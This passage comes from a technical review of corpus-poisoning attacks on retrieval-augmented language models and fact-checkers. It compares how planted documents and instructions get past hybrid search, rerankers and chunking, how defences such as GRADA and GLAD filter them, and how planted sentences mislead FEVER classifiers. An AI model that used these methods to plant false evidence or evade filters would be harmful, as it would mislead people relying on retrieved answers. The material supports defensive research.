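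Requiring both documents is also stricter than exposure as defined here. Under dense search, at least one of the two reached the top five in 72% of the 50 trials, and the paper gives no such figure for hybrid search. In a separate test, five language models received the documents directly. Given both, the models produced harmful instructions in 47% (GPT-5.3) to 93% (Llama 4) of 15 scenarios, but they never did so when given only the first. The models were not tested with only the second document, which contains the instructions. If that document works alone, a 0% rate of retrieving both could miss some successful attacks.

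### Fluent text that passes both searches

An attack that ignores BM25 can still do well against hybrid search if its text shares enough words with the question. *SilentRetrieval* optimised one planted document per question for Contriever, starting from the collection's highest-ranked passage for that question, so the document probably kept many of the question's words. On Natural Questions, hybrid search lowered exposure in the top five passages, which were given to the reader, from 76.8% to 68.1%. Attack success over all questions fell from 57.5% to 52.3%. Assuming the reader gave the attacker's answer only when it saw the planted document, the success rate given exposure was 75% without hybrid search and 77% with it, so hybrid search kept some planted documents out but did not make the reader harder to mislead.

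*SilentRetrieval* also let the attacker optimise for word overlap, but only in a pipeline that combined hybrid search with a reranker. Exposure in the top ten rose from 67.3% to 71.6%, a much smaller gain than in *Semantic Chameleon*. The text had to stay fluent and satisfy three scoring methods at once, in a collection of 361,000 passages.

In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write the planted text, rewarding both word overlap with the question and similarity under three dense retrievers. In question-answering tests with one planted text per question, each of six retrievers, including BM25 and an open-source hybrid engine, returned nearly all of the planted texts, which averaged about 30 words. Text that satisfies both rankings can therefore be short and readable.

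### Copying the query on SciFact and NFCorpus

Attackers who know the query don't need to optimise their documents. Sung and colleagues planted five documents for one query at a time and checked whether any entered the top ten. Their hybrid merged BM25 with latent semantic analysis, the older vector method, by reciprocal rank fusion with a constant of 60. In the results below, each planted document contained the full query followed by instructions aimed at a language model. "Relevant evidence" is the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the top ten.

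| Collection | Search | Exposure | Relevant evidence before | Relevant evidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | BM25 | 100% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| SciFact | Latent semantic analysis | 100% | 45.3% | 36.7% |
| SciFact | Hybrid | 100% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| NFCorpus | BM25 | 87.6% | 67.8% | 61.9% |
| NFCorpus | Latent semantic analysis | 82.4% | 56.3% | 49.8% |
| NFCorpus | Hybrid | 91.0% | 62.2% | 55.1% |

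On NFCorpus, hybrid search was more exposed to planted evidence than either BM25 or latent semantic analysis alone. Reciprocal rank fusion can produce this result because a document that ranks first in one list and just outside the top ten in the other usually ends up in the merged top ten. Hybrid search also found less relevant evidence than BM25 alone, both before and after the attack, because merging BM25's ranking with the weaker one from latent semantic analysis moved good documents down.

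A stronger dense retriever would improve accuracy on the clean collection but would probably not keep these documents out. Sung and colleagues tested the dense retriever BGE-small separately, and copies of the query had full exposure under it. Adding the instructions lowered exposure only on NFCorpus, to 98.8%. If BM25 and BGE-small both rank the copies near the top, merging the two rankings will keep them there.

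In *Semantic Chameleon*, by contrast, inserting keywords into the planted documents failed in all 25 settings tested. Those documents were more than 300 tokens long, the keywords made up at most 15% of them, and both documents of a pair had to be retrieved. Sung and colleagues' documents contained the full query, and only one of the five had to be retrieved.

All of these results measure retrieval, and even 100% exposure could leave every verdict unchanged. The loss of relevant evidence is a more direct sign of harm, and it affected about 12% of SciFact queries under hybrid search.

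One defense is to discard any document that contains nearly all of the query's words. Sung and colleagues tested this with hybrid search, weighting words by rarity and setting the limit at 95%. This removed every planted document that copied the full query. On SciFact, ranking quality on the clean collection (measured from 0 to 1) fell only slightly, from 0.465 to 0.440. On NFCorpus it halved, from 0.267 to 0.134, probably because the queries are so short that many legitimate documents contain every word. Planted documents that used only four of the query's words still reached the top ten for 78.0% of SciFact queries and 22.3% of NFCorpus queries. A limit of 40% stopped most of these attacks too, but it reduced ranking quality on the clean collections to below 0.1.

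### How much of the wording an attacker must guess

To test partial knowledge, Sung and colleagues gave the attacker two or four words drawn at random from each query, excluding very short or very common words. They again planted five documents per query and searched with the hybrid retriever.

| Queries | Usable words per query | Two words known | Exposure | Four words known | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
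| SciFact, 162 long queries | 10.6 | 20% of the query | 39.5% | 40% of the query | 89.5% |
| SciFact, all 300 | 8.3 | 28% | 50.7% | 55% | 94.0% |
| NFCorpus, all 323 | 2.5 | 81% | 84.8% | 97% | 90.1% |

NFCorpus is a weak test of partial knowledge because two words are the whole query in more than half of the cases. On the long SciFact queries, which test it better, exposure more than doubled when the attacker knew four words instead of two.

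The increase may be so steep because much depends on whether the attacker has the rarest word. Two words drawn at random from the seven in the Starrcade claim include "Starrcade" 29% of the time, and four words include it 57% of the time. With the weights used earlier, any pair that includes the name has a BM25 score of at least 13.8, while the best pair without it scores 8.8. The random draw probably understates the danger for claims about named people, places or events, because a real attacker wouldn't choose words at random and can assume that the query will include the name.

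Rephrasing a question weakens attacks written for its exact wording. When Hu and colleagues paraphrased the questions, the success rates of four earlier attacks fell by 40–50%. The success rate of their own attack, which was trained on reworded questions as well, fell by only 7%. These tests used dense search, which is less sensitive to wording than BM25, so the losses under hybrid search could be larger.

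An attacker who doesn't know the queries is in a much weaker position. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) tested 100 planted passages against a broad set of unknown queries, using only dense search. Passages stuffed with query text failed to reach even the top 100. Passages optimised for vectors did better, but Zhong and colleagues' 0% under BM25 suggests that a hybrid would rank such text low. Hybrid search is therefore most useful against attackers who want a few passages to appear for many queries, or who optimise for vectors and neglect the words. It offers little protection for a single widely shared claim, because the claim's names and dates are public.

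## Reranking and chunking as filters on planted passages

Text that copies the claim ranks high in sparse, dense and hybrid search, so the reranker is the next component that could remove it. Most rerankers are *cross-encoders*, models that process the query and one passage as a single text and output a relevance score. Each word of the query can therefore influence how the model processes each word of the passage, unlike in a dense retriever, which encodes the two separately. The string "1988 event annual wrestling Starrcade began" may have nearly the same vector as the Starrcade claim, because word order hardly affects vector similarity. A cross-encoder can still give the string a low score, because its words don't form a statement.

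A cross-encoder adds latency because it runs once for every candidate. In *SilentRetrieval*'s tests, one with 22 million parameters added about 120 milliseconds per query, and one with 220 million added 340.

Cross-encoders learn from queries paired with relevant and irrelevant passages, so their scores measure relevance rather than truth. If someone asks when Starrcade began, the false sentence "The first Starrcade took place in 1988" is as relevant as the same sentence with the correct year, 1983. Reranking will therefore probably remove planted text that is incoherent or off-topic but keep false passages that are fluent and on topic.

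### Exposure before and after reranking

*Can It Reach the Generator?* tracked attack texts through each stage of a product search. The attacker added text to the description of a product that the reranker had originally placed tenth, and the attack succeeded if the generating language model then included the product in its three recommendations. The reranker was a language model that ordered ten candidates at once, not a cross-encoder, and it passed on the top five. The ranges below cover BM25 and dense retrieval, with 200 queries each.

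| Added text | Reached the reranker | Reached the reader | Product recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings (three attacks) | 66.5–79.5% | 1.0–6.5% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Fixed instruction | 50.5–68.0% | 15.5–25.5% | 12.0–17.5% |
| Fluent text in the style of a review | 89.5–95.0% | 61.0–61.5% | 46.5–47.0% |
| Fluent reasoning that repeats the query | 91.0–98.5% | 62.5–72.5% | 48.0–59.0% |

The optimised strings usually survived the first search but almost never lifted the product from tenth place into the top five. They therefore failed to promote the product, but it was not clearly demoted. The fluent reasoning promoted it on about two thirds of the queries. A cross-encoder might respond less to such text than a language model, which can treat it as an argument or an instruction.

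In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) tested a standard cross-encoder, BGE-reranker, in question answering. They planted one passage for each of 100 questions per dataset. The first search returned ten passages, and the reranker passed five to the language model. Each planted passage opens with the question, followed by a fluent false answer in those from PoisonedRAG and an instruction to the language model in the others. The figures are percentages of all questions, and attack success is for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

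| Dataset | Planted text | Exposure, no reranker | Exposure, reranker | Attack success, no reranker | Attack success, reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | False answer | 99 | 100 | 55.7 | 46.5 |
| Natural Questions | Instruction | 96 | 47 | 98.0 | 43.0 |
| MS MARCO | False answer | 98 | 98 | 46.5 | 34.0 |
| MS MARCO | Instruction | 89 | 48 | 88.0 | 43.0 |
| HotpotQA | False answer | 100 | 98 | 59.0 | 56.6 |
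| HotpotQA | Instruction | 100 | 98 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, the reranker roughly halved exposure to the planted instructions, which have little to do with the question, but did not filter out the planted false answers. On HotpotQA it removed almost nothing. Questions in that dataset combine several subjects, so a passage that repeats the whole question probably matches it better than any genuine passage.

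Attack success with false answers fell by 9 points on Natural Questions and 12.5 on MS MARCO, although exposure did not fall. The reader must therefore have given the false answer less often when it received the planted passage. This is probably because the reranker also picked better honest passages out of the ten, as the rise in correct answers on Natural Questions from 33.3% to 43.5% suggests.

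Reranking had the opposite effect in *SilentRetrieval*, where a cross-encoder lowered exposure in the reader's five passages from 76.8% to 62.4% and attack success from 57.5% to 46.8%. By the same estimate as for hybrid search, success given exposure stayed at 75%, so the reranker kept some planted documents out but did not help the reader resist the rest. The planted documents are existing passages with some words replaced and a false sentence added at the end, so they probably answer the question less directly than PoisonedRAG's do.

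Using a reranker ten times the size of the 22-million-parameter model reduced exposure in the top ten only slightly, from 73.2% to 68.4%. When the attacker added the reranker's score to the optimisation, exposure with the smaller model rose to 79.4%, compared with 84.6% without any reranker, and attack success rose to 51.2%. This took 42 minutes per document instead of 15, and the attacker used the same family of reranker as the defender. *VerTox* (2026) attacked four neural ranking models directly, with generated documents modelled on the top honest results. Targeting only the first one or two results was enough to reduce ranking quality sharply.

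### When chunking separates the bait from the falsehood

Many systems split long documents into *chunks* and index each chunk with its own vector. Suppose a planted article opens with the question "When did Starrcade begin?", continues with some history of wrestling, and gives the false date in its third paragraph. After splitting, the opening chunk ranks high but doesn't contain the false date. The chunk with the date lacks the copied question, so it may rank lower. The reader model may then receive only the opening chunk, which can't mislead it, but a study that counts any planted chunk would still record full exposure.

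This protection is probably weaker in fact-checking, where the query is the claim itself. A chunk that copies the claim already asserts the falsehood, even if chunking cuts off the supporting argument.

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect of chunking and reranking on question answering. It used chunks of 128, 256 and 512 characters, three dense retrievers and two rerankers, MonoT5 and BGE-Reranker-Base. Its attack success rate is the share of all target questions for which the model's answer matches the attacker's. The figures below are averages over six language models on Natural Questions.

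| Attack | Search and reader only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 89.7% | 13.3% |
| The RAG Paradox | 92.7% | 17.5% |
| Joint-GCG | 93.5% | 31.9% |
| CRCP, designed for the whole pipeline | 93.5% | 93.6% |

On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, the success rates of the three earlier attacks also fell to between 15% and 37%. CRCP, Nie and colleagues' own attack, optimises a document for the first search and a stand-in reranker together, keeps each chunk coherent, and tries to make the text work wherever the chunk boundaries fall. Its success rate with GPT-4o fell from 92.2% to 55.8% without the reranker part and to 43.4% without the coherence part. The paper calls the reranker part the most important, but removing the coherence part reduced success more. When optimised for the first search alone, the attack succeeded only 14.2% of the time.

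CRCP succeeded less often with small chunks, on roughly 80–85% of questions with 128-character chunks compared with about 90% with 512-character chunks. With the smallest chunks, its success rate fell further, to 70–77%, when the system computed the vectors from the whole document before splitting it.

These tables report attack success but not exposure, and they show only the combined effect of chunking and reranking. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that reranking alone can't explain the fall in attack success. On Natural Questions, their cross-encoder did not reduce exposure to PoisonedRAG's passages and lowered attack success by less than 10 points with each of five readers, while Nie and colleagues measured an average drop of 76 points. If the two set-ups are comparable, chunking must account for most of that drop.

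Nie and colleagues offer direct evidence for this. They divided the question's similarity to a document's best-matching chunk by its similarity to the whole document. With 128-character chunks, the median ratio was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.81 for CRCP. The PoisonedRAG figure is hard to explain, because PoisonedRAG puts the question at the start of the document. A typical question is well under 128 characters, so the opening chunk should match it about as well as the whole document does.

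Document length raises another doubt. With 512-character chunks, the median for PoisonedRAG was still only about 0.7. A document that fits into one chunk would score exactly 1, so most of the planted documents must have been longer than 512 characters. But an example PoisonedRAG passage printed by Zheng and colleagues is only about 240 characters long, and the planted texts in *Confundo* average 30 words. Chunks of 256 characters or more would usually leave such texts whole, so attackers can avoid much of the problem by keeping their texts short. This may also be why Pereira and colleagues found no clear effect when they split documents in four ways.

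Splitting documents can also be a deliberate defence. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) divide each document into fragments, compute a vector for each, and average the vectors of several fragments at a time. They then search with every combination and keep the documents that appear most often. Ordinary chunking ranks a document by its best chunk, whereas averaging dilutes that chunk. If one fragment has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and another 0.1, their average scores 0.5 and ranks below a genuine document whose fragments both score 0.6. The defence lowered exposure, which the paper calls attack success, in tests that hid attack text inside irrelevant documents. Averaging would have little effect on a planted article that discusses the claim in every paragraph.

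### GRADA, a reranker built to resist planted text

A planted passage that copies the question resembles the question more than it resembles the honest passages. GRADA, the reranker that Zheng and colleagues designed, uses this difference. It retrieves ten passages and links each pair $i,j$ with a weight

$$w_{ij}=\max\big(\text{sim}(i,j)-\alpha\,[\text{sim}(i,q)+\text{sim}(j,q)],\;0\big),$$

where $q$ is the question and $\alpha$ is 0.4. Similarity between passages strengthens a link and similarity to the question weakens it. Each passage then receives a score from its neighbours, by the method that Google's PageRank applied to web pages:

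$$s_i=\frac{1-d}{n}+d\sum_j\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{jk}}\,s_j$$

with $d=0.85$ and $n=10$. The reader gets the five passages with the highest scores.

Suppose there are nine honest passages and one planted copy, and that similarity to the question is 0.5 for each honest passage and 0.9 for the planted one. Zheng and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.82 between honest passages and 0.35 between planted and honest ones. The link between two honest passages is then $0.82-0.4\times1.0=0.42$. The link between the planted passage and an honest one is $0.35-0.4\times1.4=-0.21$, which becomes zero. With no links, the planted passage scores only $0.15/10=0.015$, while each honest passage scores 0.1.

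In tests with one planted PoisonedRAG passage per question, GRADA lowered exposure from 99% to 13% on Natural Questions, from 98% to 19% on MS MARCO and from 100% to 19% on HotpotQA. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the reader, attack success on the same datasets fell from 55.7% to 3.0%, from 46.5% to 8.5% and from 59.0% to 10.0%, respectively. GRADA needs no extra language model calls and took about 0.05 seconds per question.

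How much GRADA reduces accuracy on collections without planted passages depends on the questions and the reader model. The figures below are the percentages of exactly correct answers without and with GRADA on these collections.

| Reader | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.6 → 62.0 | 76.0 → 75.3 | 64.3 → 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 → 62.0 | 65.0 → 65.0 | 60.7 → 51.0 |
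| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0 → 54.7 | 55.0 → 57.0 | 56.7 → 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.7 → 54.7 | 53.7 → 53.0 | 60.0 → 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.7 → 44.7 | 51.0 → 48.7 | 46.0 → 30.0 |

Losses are largest on HotpotQA, at 10 to 28 points. Its questions require documents about different subjects, and GRADA tends to discard a passage that resembles none of the others, even when it contains the missing fact. Fact-checkers would face the same problem with claims that combine several facts or that only one source corrects.

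GRADA also assumes that planted passages are a minority. When half of the ten retrieved passages were planted, it filtered out only 38% of the planted ones. Planted passages for the same question tend to resemble one another, so several of them can link to one another. Zheng and colleagues propose first using clustering to merge near-identical passages. Other researchers have tested this kind of filter on fact-checkers.

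All four attacks in the evaluation come from earlier work, and none targets GRADA. An attacker who knew about GRADA could take a genuine passage and change only the date, as *RAGuard*'s rewrites do. The altered passage would have nearly the same links as the original, so GRADA would be unlikely to rank it lower.

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) tests its reranker against attacks designed to evade it and reports that the reranker still worked. The reranker randomly drops words from a passage, or switches off parts of the retriever, and measures how much the effect on the similarity score varies between runs. Passages that owe their rank to a few optimised words tend to vary more, so the reranker moves them down. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, the reranker cut exposure in the top 50 to around 30%. Yin and colleagues do not claim that every planted passage is unstable in this way, and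 a fluent false article that is relevant throughout may well be as stable as a genuine one.

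## Trained claim classifiers given fabricated articles

Rerankers let through most false passages that are fluent and on topic, so the reader model has to resist them. Du and colleagues ran what seems to be the first large experiment on how claim classifiers handle fabricated articles. They tested seven fact-checking systems on the benchmarks FEVER, SciFact and CovidFact (a set of claims about COVID-19). All seven did worse once the fabricated articles were in the collection.

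### The verdict as natural language inference

Most claim classifiers treat the verdict as *natural language inference*, in which a model decides whether one text (the premise) entails a second text (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) describes FEVER as this task combined with search. According to *DeSePtion* (2020), early FEVER systems retrieved documents, selected sentences from them, and then applied an entailment module. The selected sentences are the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. Entailment becomes "supported", contradiction "refuted", and anything else "not enough information".

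The inference task treats the premise as true by definition. If the premise is a planted sentence that gives 1988 as the year of the first Starrcade, a classifier that answers "supported" is correct, because the sentence does entail that part of the claim. The training data gives the classifier no basis for rejecting the sentence as false. Du and colleagues point out that fact-checking benchmarks are built on the assumption that everything in the collection is factual.

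### Accuracy on FEVER

The three FEVER systems were KGAT, CorefBERT and MLA, all near the top of the benchmark's leaderboard. In each, a selector ranks the sentences on the retrieved pages, and the classifier reads the top five. CorefBERT uses KGAT's design with a different underlying language model, so similar results from these two are not independent evidence.

Du and colleagues attacked only claims whose correct label was "refuted" or "not enough information", in equal numbers, and tried to make the systems answer "supported". The figures below are percentages of claims labelled correctly. In the second column, at most one planted sentence could reach the classifier. In the last column, the systems could search only the planted articles.

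| System | Clean | One planted sentence | All planted articles | Planted articles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | 73.05 | 34.80 | 28.59 | 21.18 |
| KGAT | 70.76 | 34.08 | 29.02 | 23.43 |
| MLA | 75.92 | 60.93 | 51.86 | 29.05 |

Under the full attack, CorefBERT and KGAT scored below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. A single planted sentence was enough to cause more than 85% of their losses.

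These figures measure accuracy, but for CorefBERT they closely track attack success, because most of the labels that changed became "supported" and other changes were rare. The document search returned a planted article for 87% of claims, so at most 87% were exposed. If accuracy fell only on exposed claims, CorefBERT lost at least 51 points on them.

The planted sentences also pushed genuine ones out of the top five, which could lower accuracy by itself. To test this, Du and colleagues replaced the planted sentences with random Wikipedia sentences. KGAT's accuracy then fell by 6.6 points on refuted claims, compared with 30.1 with the planted sentences, and by 7.7 points on claims without evidence, compared with 53.4. Most of the damage therefore came from the content of the planted sentences.

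Giving the classifier ten sentences instead of five did not help. With one planted sentence among them, KGAT's loss on refuted claims stayed at about 24 points, and its loss on claims without evidence rose slightly, from 49.5 to 50.8. Retrieving more passages had helped Wu and colleagues' language model fact-checkers because most of the added passages were genuine. But KGAT already had four genuine sentences for each planted one, and the sentences ranked sixth to tenth probably added little relevant information.

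Human reviewers might not catch such text either. Du and colleagues showed crowdworkers the evidence for 1,000 claims and asked which items a machine had written. The workers found 23.6% of the machine-written items, and just under half of the items they flagged were machine-written.

### Refuted claims and claims without evidence

The collection contains at least one genuine sentence that contradicts each refuted claim, but none that contradicts a claim labelled "not enough information", so the planted articles may be the only text that addresses such a claim directly. This made a large difference to accuracy.

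| System | Correct label | Clean | One planted sentence | All planted articles | Planted articles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorefBERT | Refuted | 74.03 | 47.22 | 39.63 | 27.09 |
| CorefBERT | Not enough information | 72.07 | 22.38 | 17.54 | 15.26 |
| KGAT | Refuted | 72.50 | 48.63 | 42.45 | 31.47 |
| KGAT | Not enough information | 69.01 | 19.52 | 15.59 | 15.38 |
| MLA | Refuted | 78.71 | 73.04 | 71.84 | 29.76 |
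| MLA | Not enough information | 73.13 | 48.81 | 31.87 | 28.33 |

Claims without honest evidence were much more vulnerable to planted text, although planted sentences made up about the same share of the selected sentences for claims with and without such evidence. The difference therefore comes mainly from how often planted sentences succeed once they are selected. Honest evidence gives the classifier something to weigh against the planted text. Du and colleagues compare claims that lack it to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little or nothing reliable.

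A classifier that labels a refuted claim "supported" has missed or underweighted contradicting evidence that may have been in its input. Giving that label to a claim without evidence may instead be a correct reading of the input, because the original label describes the collection before the attack, and the collection now contains support. A classifier could avoid this second error only by discounting the source or by using knowledge from outside the collection.

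CorefBERT and KGAT were more accurate on refuted claims even when they could search only planted articles. Du and colleagues suggest that the underlying language models had learned facts in training that made some false claims seem less plausible, an effect that could be stronger in larger reader models.

### Why MLA lost less

Under the full attack, MLA was 23 points more accurate than KGAT, compared with 5 points on the clean collection. One possible reason is that MLA's sentence selector was trained on *hard negatives*, which are irrelevant sentences taken from the same documents as the relevant ones, so it had to learn more than whether a sentence mentions the right subject. With only planted articles, when there were no genuine sentences to select, MLA's lead shrank to 6 points overall and disappeared on refuted claims.

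Du and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the selectors of MLA and KGAT. The last two columns show accuracy under the full attack.

| Selector | Classifier | Planted share of selected sentences | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | MLA | 50.1% | 71.84 | 31.87 |
| MLA | KGAT | 50.1% | 49.89 | 18.18 |
| KGAT | MLA | 62.5% | 23.42 | 30.24 |
| KGAT | KGAT | 62.5% | 42.45 | 15.59 |

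On refuted claims, the choice of selector clearly matters. KGAT's classifier gained 7 points with MLA's selector, while MLA's classifier lost 48 points with KGAT's. The selectors differ less in how many planted sentences they picked, with an average of 2.5 out of five for MLA's and 3.1 for KGAT's. This small difference could still affect the result because one more genuine sentence may be the one that refutes the claim.

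The selector can't be the whole explanation, though, because MLA's classifier did worse than KGAT's when both used KGAT's selector. Du and colleagues think each classifier had adapted in training to its own selector's sentences and did worse with others. They don't report clean accuracy for the swapped pairs, so some of the 48 points might be lost even without an attack.

On claims without evidence, switching the selector changed accuracy by less than 3 points, while MLA's classifier was about 14 points more accurate than KGAT's with either selector. This is expected if no genuine sentence settles the claim. MLA therefore seems to have two advantages: its selector keeps refuting evidence, and its classifier is less likely to accept a claim on planted evidence alone.

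### SciFact, CovidFact and crawled news

The document search on FEVER was partly simulated. A planted article counted as found if its keywords led to one of the same Wikipedia pages as the claim's keywords. In practice, an attacker would have to get the article into Wikipedia under a suitable title. SciFact avoids this problem because its systems rank the text of abstracts directly. For SciFact, Du and colleagues generated articles in the style of a medical news site and tested 300 claims.

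VeriSci and SciKGAT both search with TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25, while ParagraphJoint compares word vectors. Planting fabricated articles lowered their scores for finding and correctly labelling abstracts from 51.0 to 25.6 (VeriSci), from 58.0 to 37.5 (SciKGAT) and from 55.5 to 41.3 (ParagraphJoint). The systems retrieved the planted articles even though the articles did not read like scientific abstracts. These drops may overstate the number of wrong verdicts, because a planted abstract in the output lowers the score even when the system also finds the genuine abstract and labels it correctly.

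CovidFact's baseline system gets its documents from Google Search and selects sentences by vector similarity. On 271 refuted claims, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 69.4% when fabricated articles were added. The benchmark has only two labels, so the system accepted about 39 more false claims. The articles were presumably added to stored search results, in which case the test left out the attacker's hardest task, getting Google to return them.

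The volume of added text matters much less than its content. The 74 million MediaCloud news articles lowered the scores of KGAT and CorefBERT by only about 3 points, while GROVER's articles lowered them by more than 40, even though there were about 75 times as many MediaCloud articles. Text written by people could still be harmful for other kinds of claims. Few people have a reason to lie about the subjects of most FEVER claims, but a contested political claim might attract human-written articles that are just as well targeted as GROVER's.

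### Sentences added to existing articles

An attacker who can edit Wikipedia can alter existing articles instead of creating new ones. In a second experiment, Du and colleagues added sentences to existing pages relevant to the claim. The systems already looked up these pages, so the results don't depend on simulated matching. The figures are again percentages of correct labels.

| Added text | CorefBERT | KGAT | MLA |
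|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.05 | 70.76 | 75.92 |
| The claim with names or numbers changed | 53.83 | 42.82 | 60.93 |
| Paraphrases of the claim | 32.62 | 37.22 | 52.72 |
| The claim itself | 4.78 | 11.90 | 25.17 |

Paraphrases did nearly as much damage as ten whole articles. Copying the claim did far more damage, which fits the earlier finding that GROVER's verbatim copies misled the classifiers especially often.

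The altered claims shouldn't have changed any verdict. For a claim about the musician Damon Albarn's debut album, one of them describes an 1822 debut album by a "Stefan Blur". Yet such sentences cut KGAT's accuracy on claims without evidence from 69.0% to 16.7%, while its accuracy on refuted claims fell by less than 4 points. MLA's accuracy on refuted claims rose from 78.7% to 81.8%. The classifiers may have treated an altered name or date as a contradiction and answered "refuted". If so, these losses of accuracy did not help an attacker who wanted the answer "supported".

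### Later attacks with fewer sentences

Attacks on the evidence remain less common than attacks that reword the claim. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba et al., 2025) counts 13 attacks on evidence and 38 on claims. Some later work has used fabricated evidence to attack fact-checking agents, but the most thorough study of trained classifiers is *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022), which attacked KGAT and CorefBERT on FEVER.

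Two attacks each added at most two sentences per claim and left the original evidence in place. The first added copies of the original evidence, rewritten to agree with the false claim. KGAT selected 94% of the rewritten sentences, and its accuracy on refuted claims fell from 71.2% to 38.4%, slightly lower than with Du and colleagues' ten articles. The second attack added new supporting sentences generated with GPT-2, an early language model. It lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 42.0% on refuted claims and from 72.4% to 32.2% on claims without evidence.

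In both attacks, Abdelnabi and Fritz generated several candidates and kept the one their own classifier scored as most supportive. Without this step, the rewritten sentences lowered accuracy on refuted claims only to 51.2%. The attacks never used KGAT's own classifier, and training the attack models on a tenth of the FEVER data worked about as well. GPT-2 was even more effective with less training, because it generated simpler sentences that supported the claim more directly.

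In this test, keeping the original sentences alongside the rewritten ones gave little protection. Accuracy was 49.2% when the rewritten sentences replaced the originals, only 2 points lower than when both were present.

Abdelnabi and Fritz also addressed a limit of the earlier experiment, in which GROVER worked from the exact claim. They wrote their planted sentences for the original claims and then had KGAT check paraphrases. With the rewriting attack, accuracy on refuted claims was 40.5% for the originals and 39.1% for the paraphrases. With the GPT-2 attack, it was 44.1% and 41.3%. Rewording the claims did not help the defender, unlike in Hu and colleagues' question-answering tests. One likely reason is that every paraphrase kept all the names in the claim, and FEVER systems look up pages by name.

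### Making a true claim look false

An attacker may also want a true claim classified as "refuted", but this proved much harder. Du and colleagues had GROVER write articles for altered versions of supported claims, and KGAT's accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.5%. With 100 counterclaims written by hand, it rose from 92% to 93%.

GROVER caused part of the problem. For the claim that Bessie Smith was a singer, it was given the hand-written counterclaim that she cannot sing, but it generated an article in which she is due to perform at a football game. Language models of that generation handled negation badly, and GROVER had probably also learned something about its subjects in training. A current model would make fewer such mistakes.

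But the classifiers also seem to be biased towards agreement. In one example from Abdelnabi and Fritz, a classifier was given the true claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*, along with the original evidence and three planted sentences that named Columbia Pictures instead. It still labelled the claim "supported", and its confidence fell only from 0.96 to 0.86. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that the classifiers rely on any sentence that agrees with the claim and give little weight to sentences that contradict it, since FEVER's training data does not include conflicting evidence.

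This would explain why a true claim survives several planted sentences when one genuine sentence supports it, and why a single planted sentence can get a false claim accepted despite a genuine refutation. Such a classifier is hard to turn against true claims, but it doesn't weigh the supporting evidence against the refuting evidence.

Their own attack on 150 true claims had limited success while the honest evidence was still in place. When they removed that evidence, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 42.0%, mostly because the classifier switched to predicting "not enough information". Adding the planted sentences then raised accuracy to 52.6%, so text written to refute the claims apparently led the classifier to label some of them true.

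### Planted evidence in the training data

Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, report that planted sentences lower a classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 46.9%. Their attack differs from those above because they planted five sentences per claim in the evidence used to train the classifier, DeBERTa, and then tested it on clean evidence. A training example might pair a true claim and its correct label with evidence that denies the claim, so the classifier probably learns a distorted relation between evidence and labels. The result doesn't show how a properly trained classifier responds to planted text in a search.

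The damage also depended on the benchmark. Over five training runs, F1 on the six-label LIAR-RAW fell by about half, from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.14. On the three-label RAWFC, it fell by about 7%, little more than the usual variation between runs.

The study also compares filters that look for odd sentences among the search results. GLAD, Qazi and colleagues' own filter, works on a principle similar to GRADA's. It gives a sentence a high suspicion score if its vector is far from those of the other results and its vocabulary differs from that of the largest cluster. GLAD keeps the ten least suspicious of twenty sentences. It removed 70–86% of the planted ones, whereas discarding ten at random would remove about 50%. On LIAR-RAW, this recovered 73–80% of the lost F1, and on clean data the filter changed F1 by no more than 0.012.

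TrustRAG, an earlier defence that splits the results into two clusters and discards the smaller one, recovered 47–70% on the same benchmark. RAGDefender, another earlier filter, recovered less than 10%. None of the planted text was written to evade GLAD. Qazi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who imitated the vocabulary of the honest results might defeat half of GLAD's test.

### Are language model verifiers any safer?

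No published experiment seems to give a trained claim classifier and a prompted language model the same planted evidence for the same claims, though several studies come close.

*On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection* (Wan, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared trained classifiers with prompted language models on tasks such as spotting fake news and rumours, using readers' comments as evidence. After a language model rewrote the comments to reverse their stance, the trained classifiers BERT and DeBERTa kept 91–92% of their clean accuracy on average. Mistral kept 99.5%, and ChatGPT's accuracy rose by about 5%. But the prompted models had little accuracy to lose. On clean fake-news data from PolitiFact, Mistral scored 54% and ChatGPT 62%, compared with 95% and 97% for the trained classifiers.

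*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) compares Llama 3 8B trained on fact-checking data with the same model without that training. The attack reworded the claims in persuasive language, while both versions read correct evidence. On FEVER, their accuracy under attack was almost the same, at 76.1% with training and 77.1% without. On FEVEROUS, a related benchmark, the trained version did better, at 76.5% compared with 69.1%. These results give no sign that training on a benchmark makes a verifier more fragile, but they don't cover false evidence.

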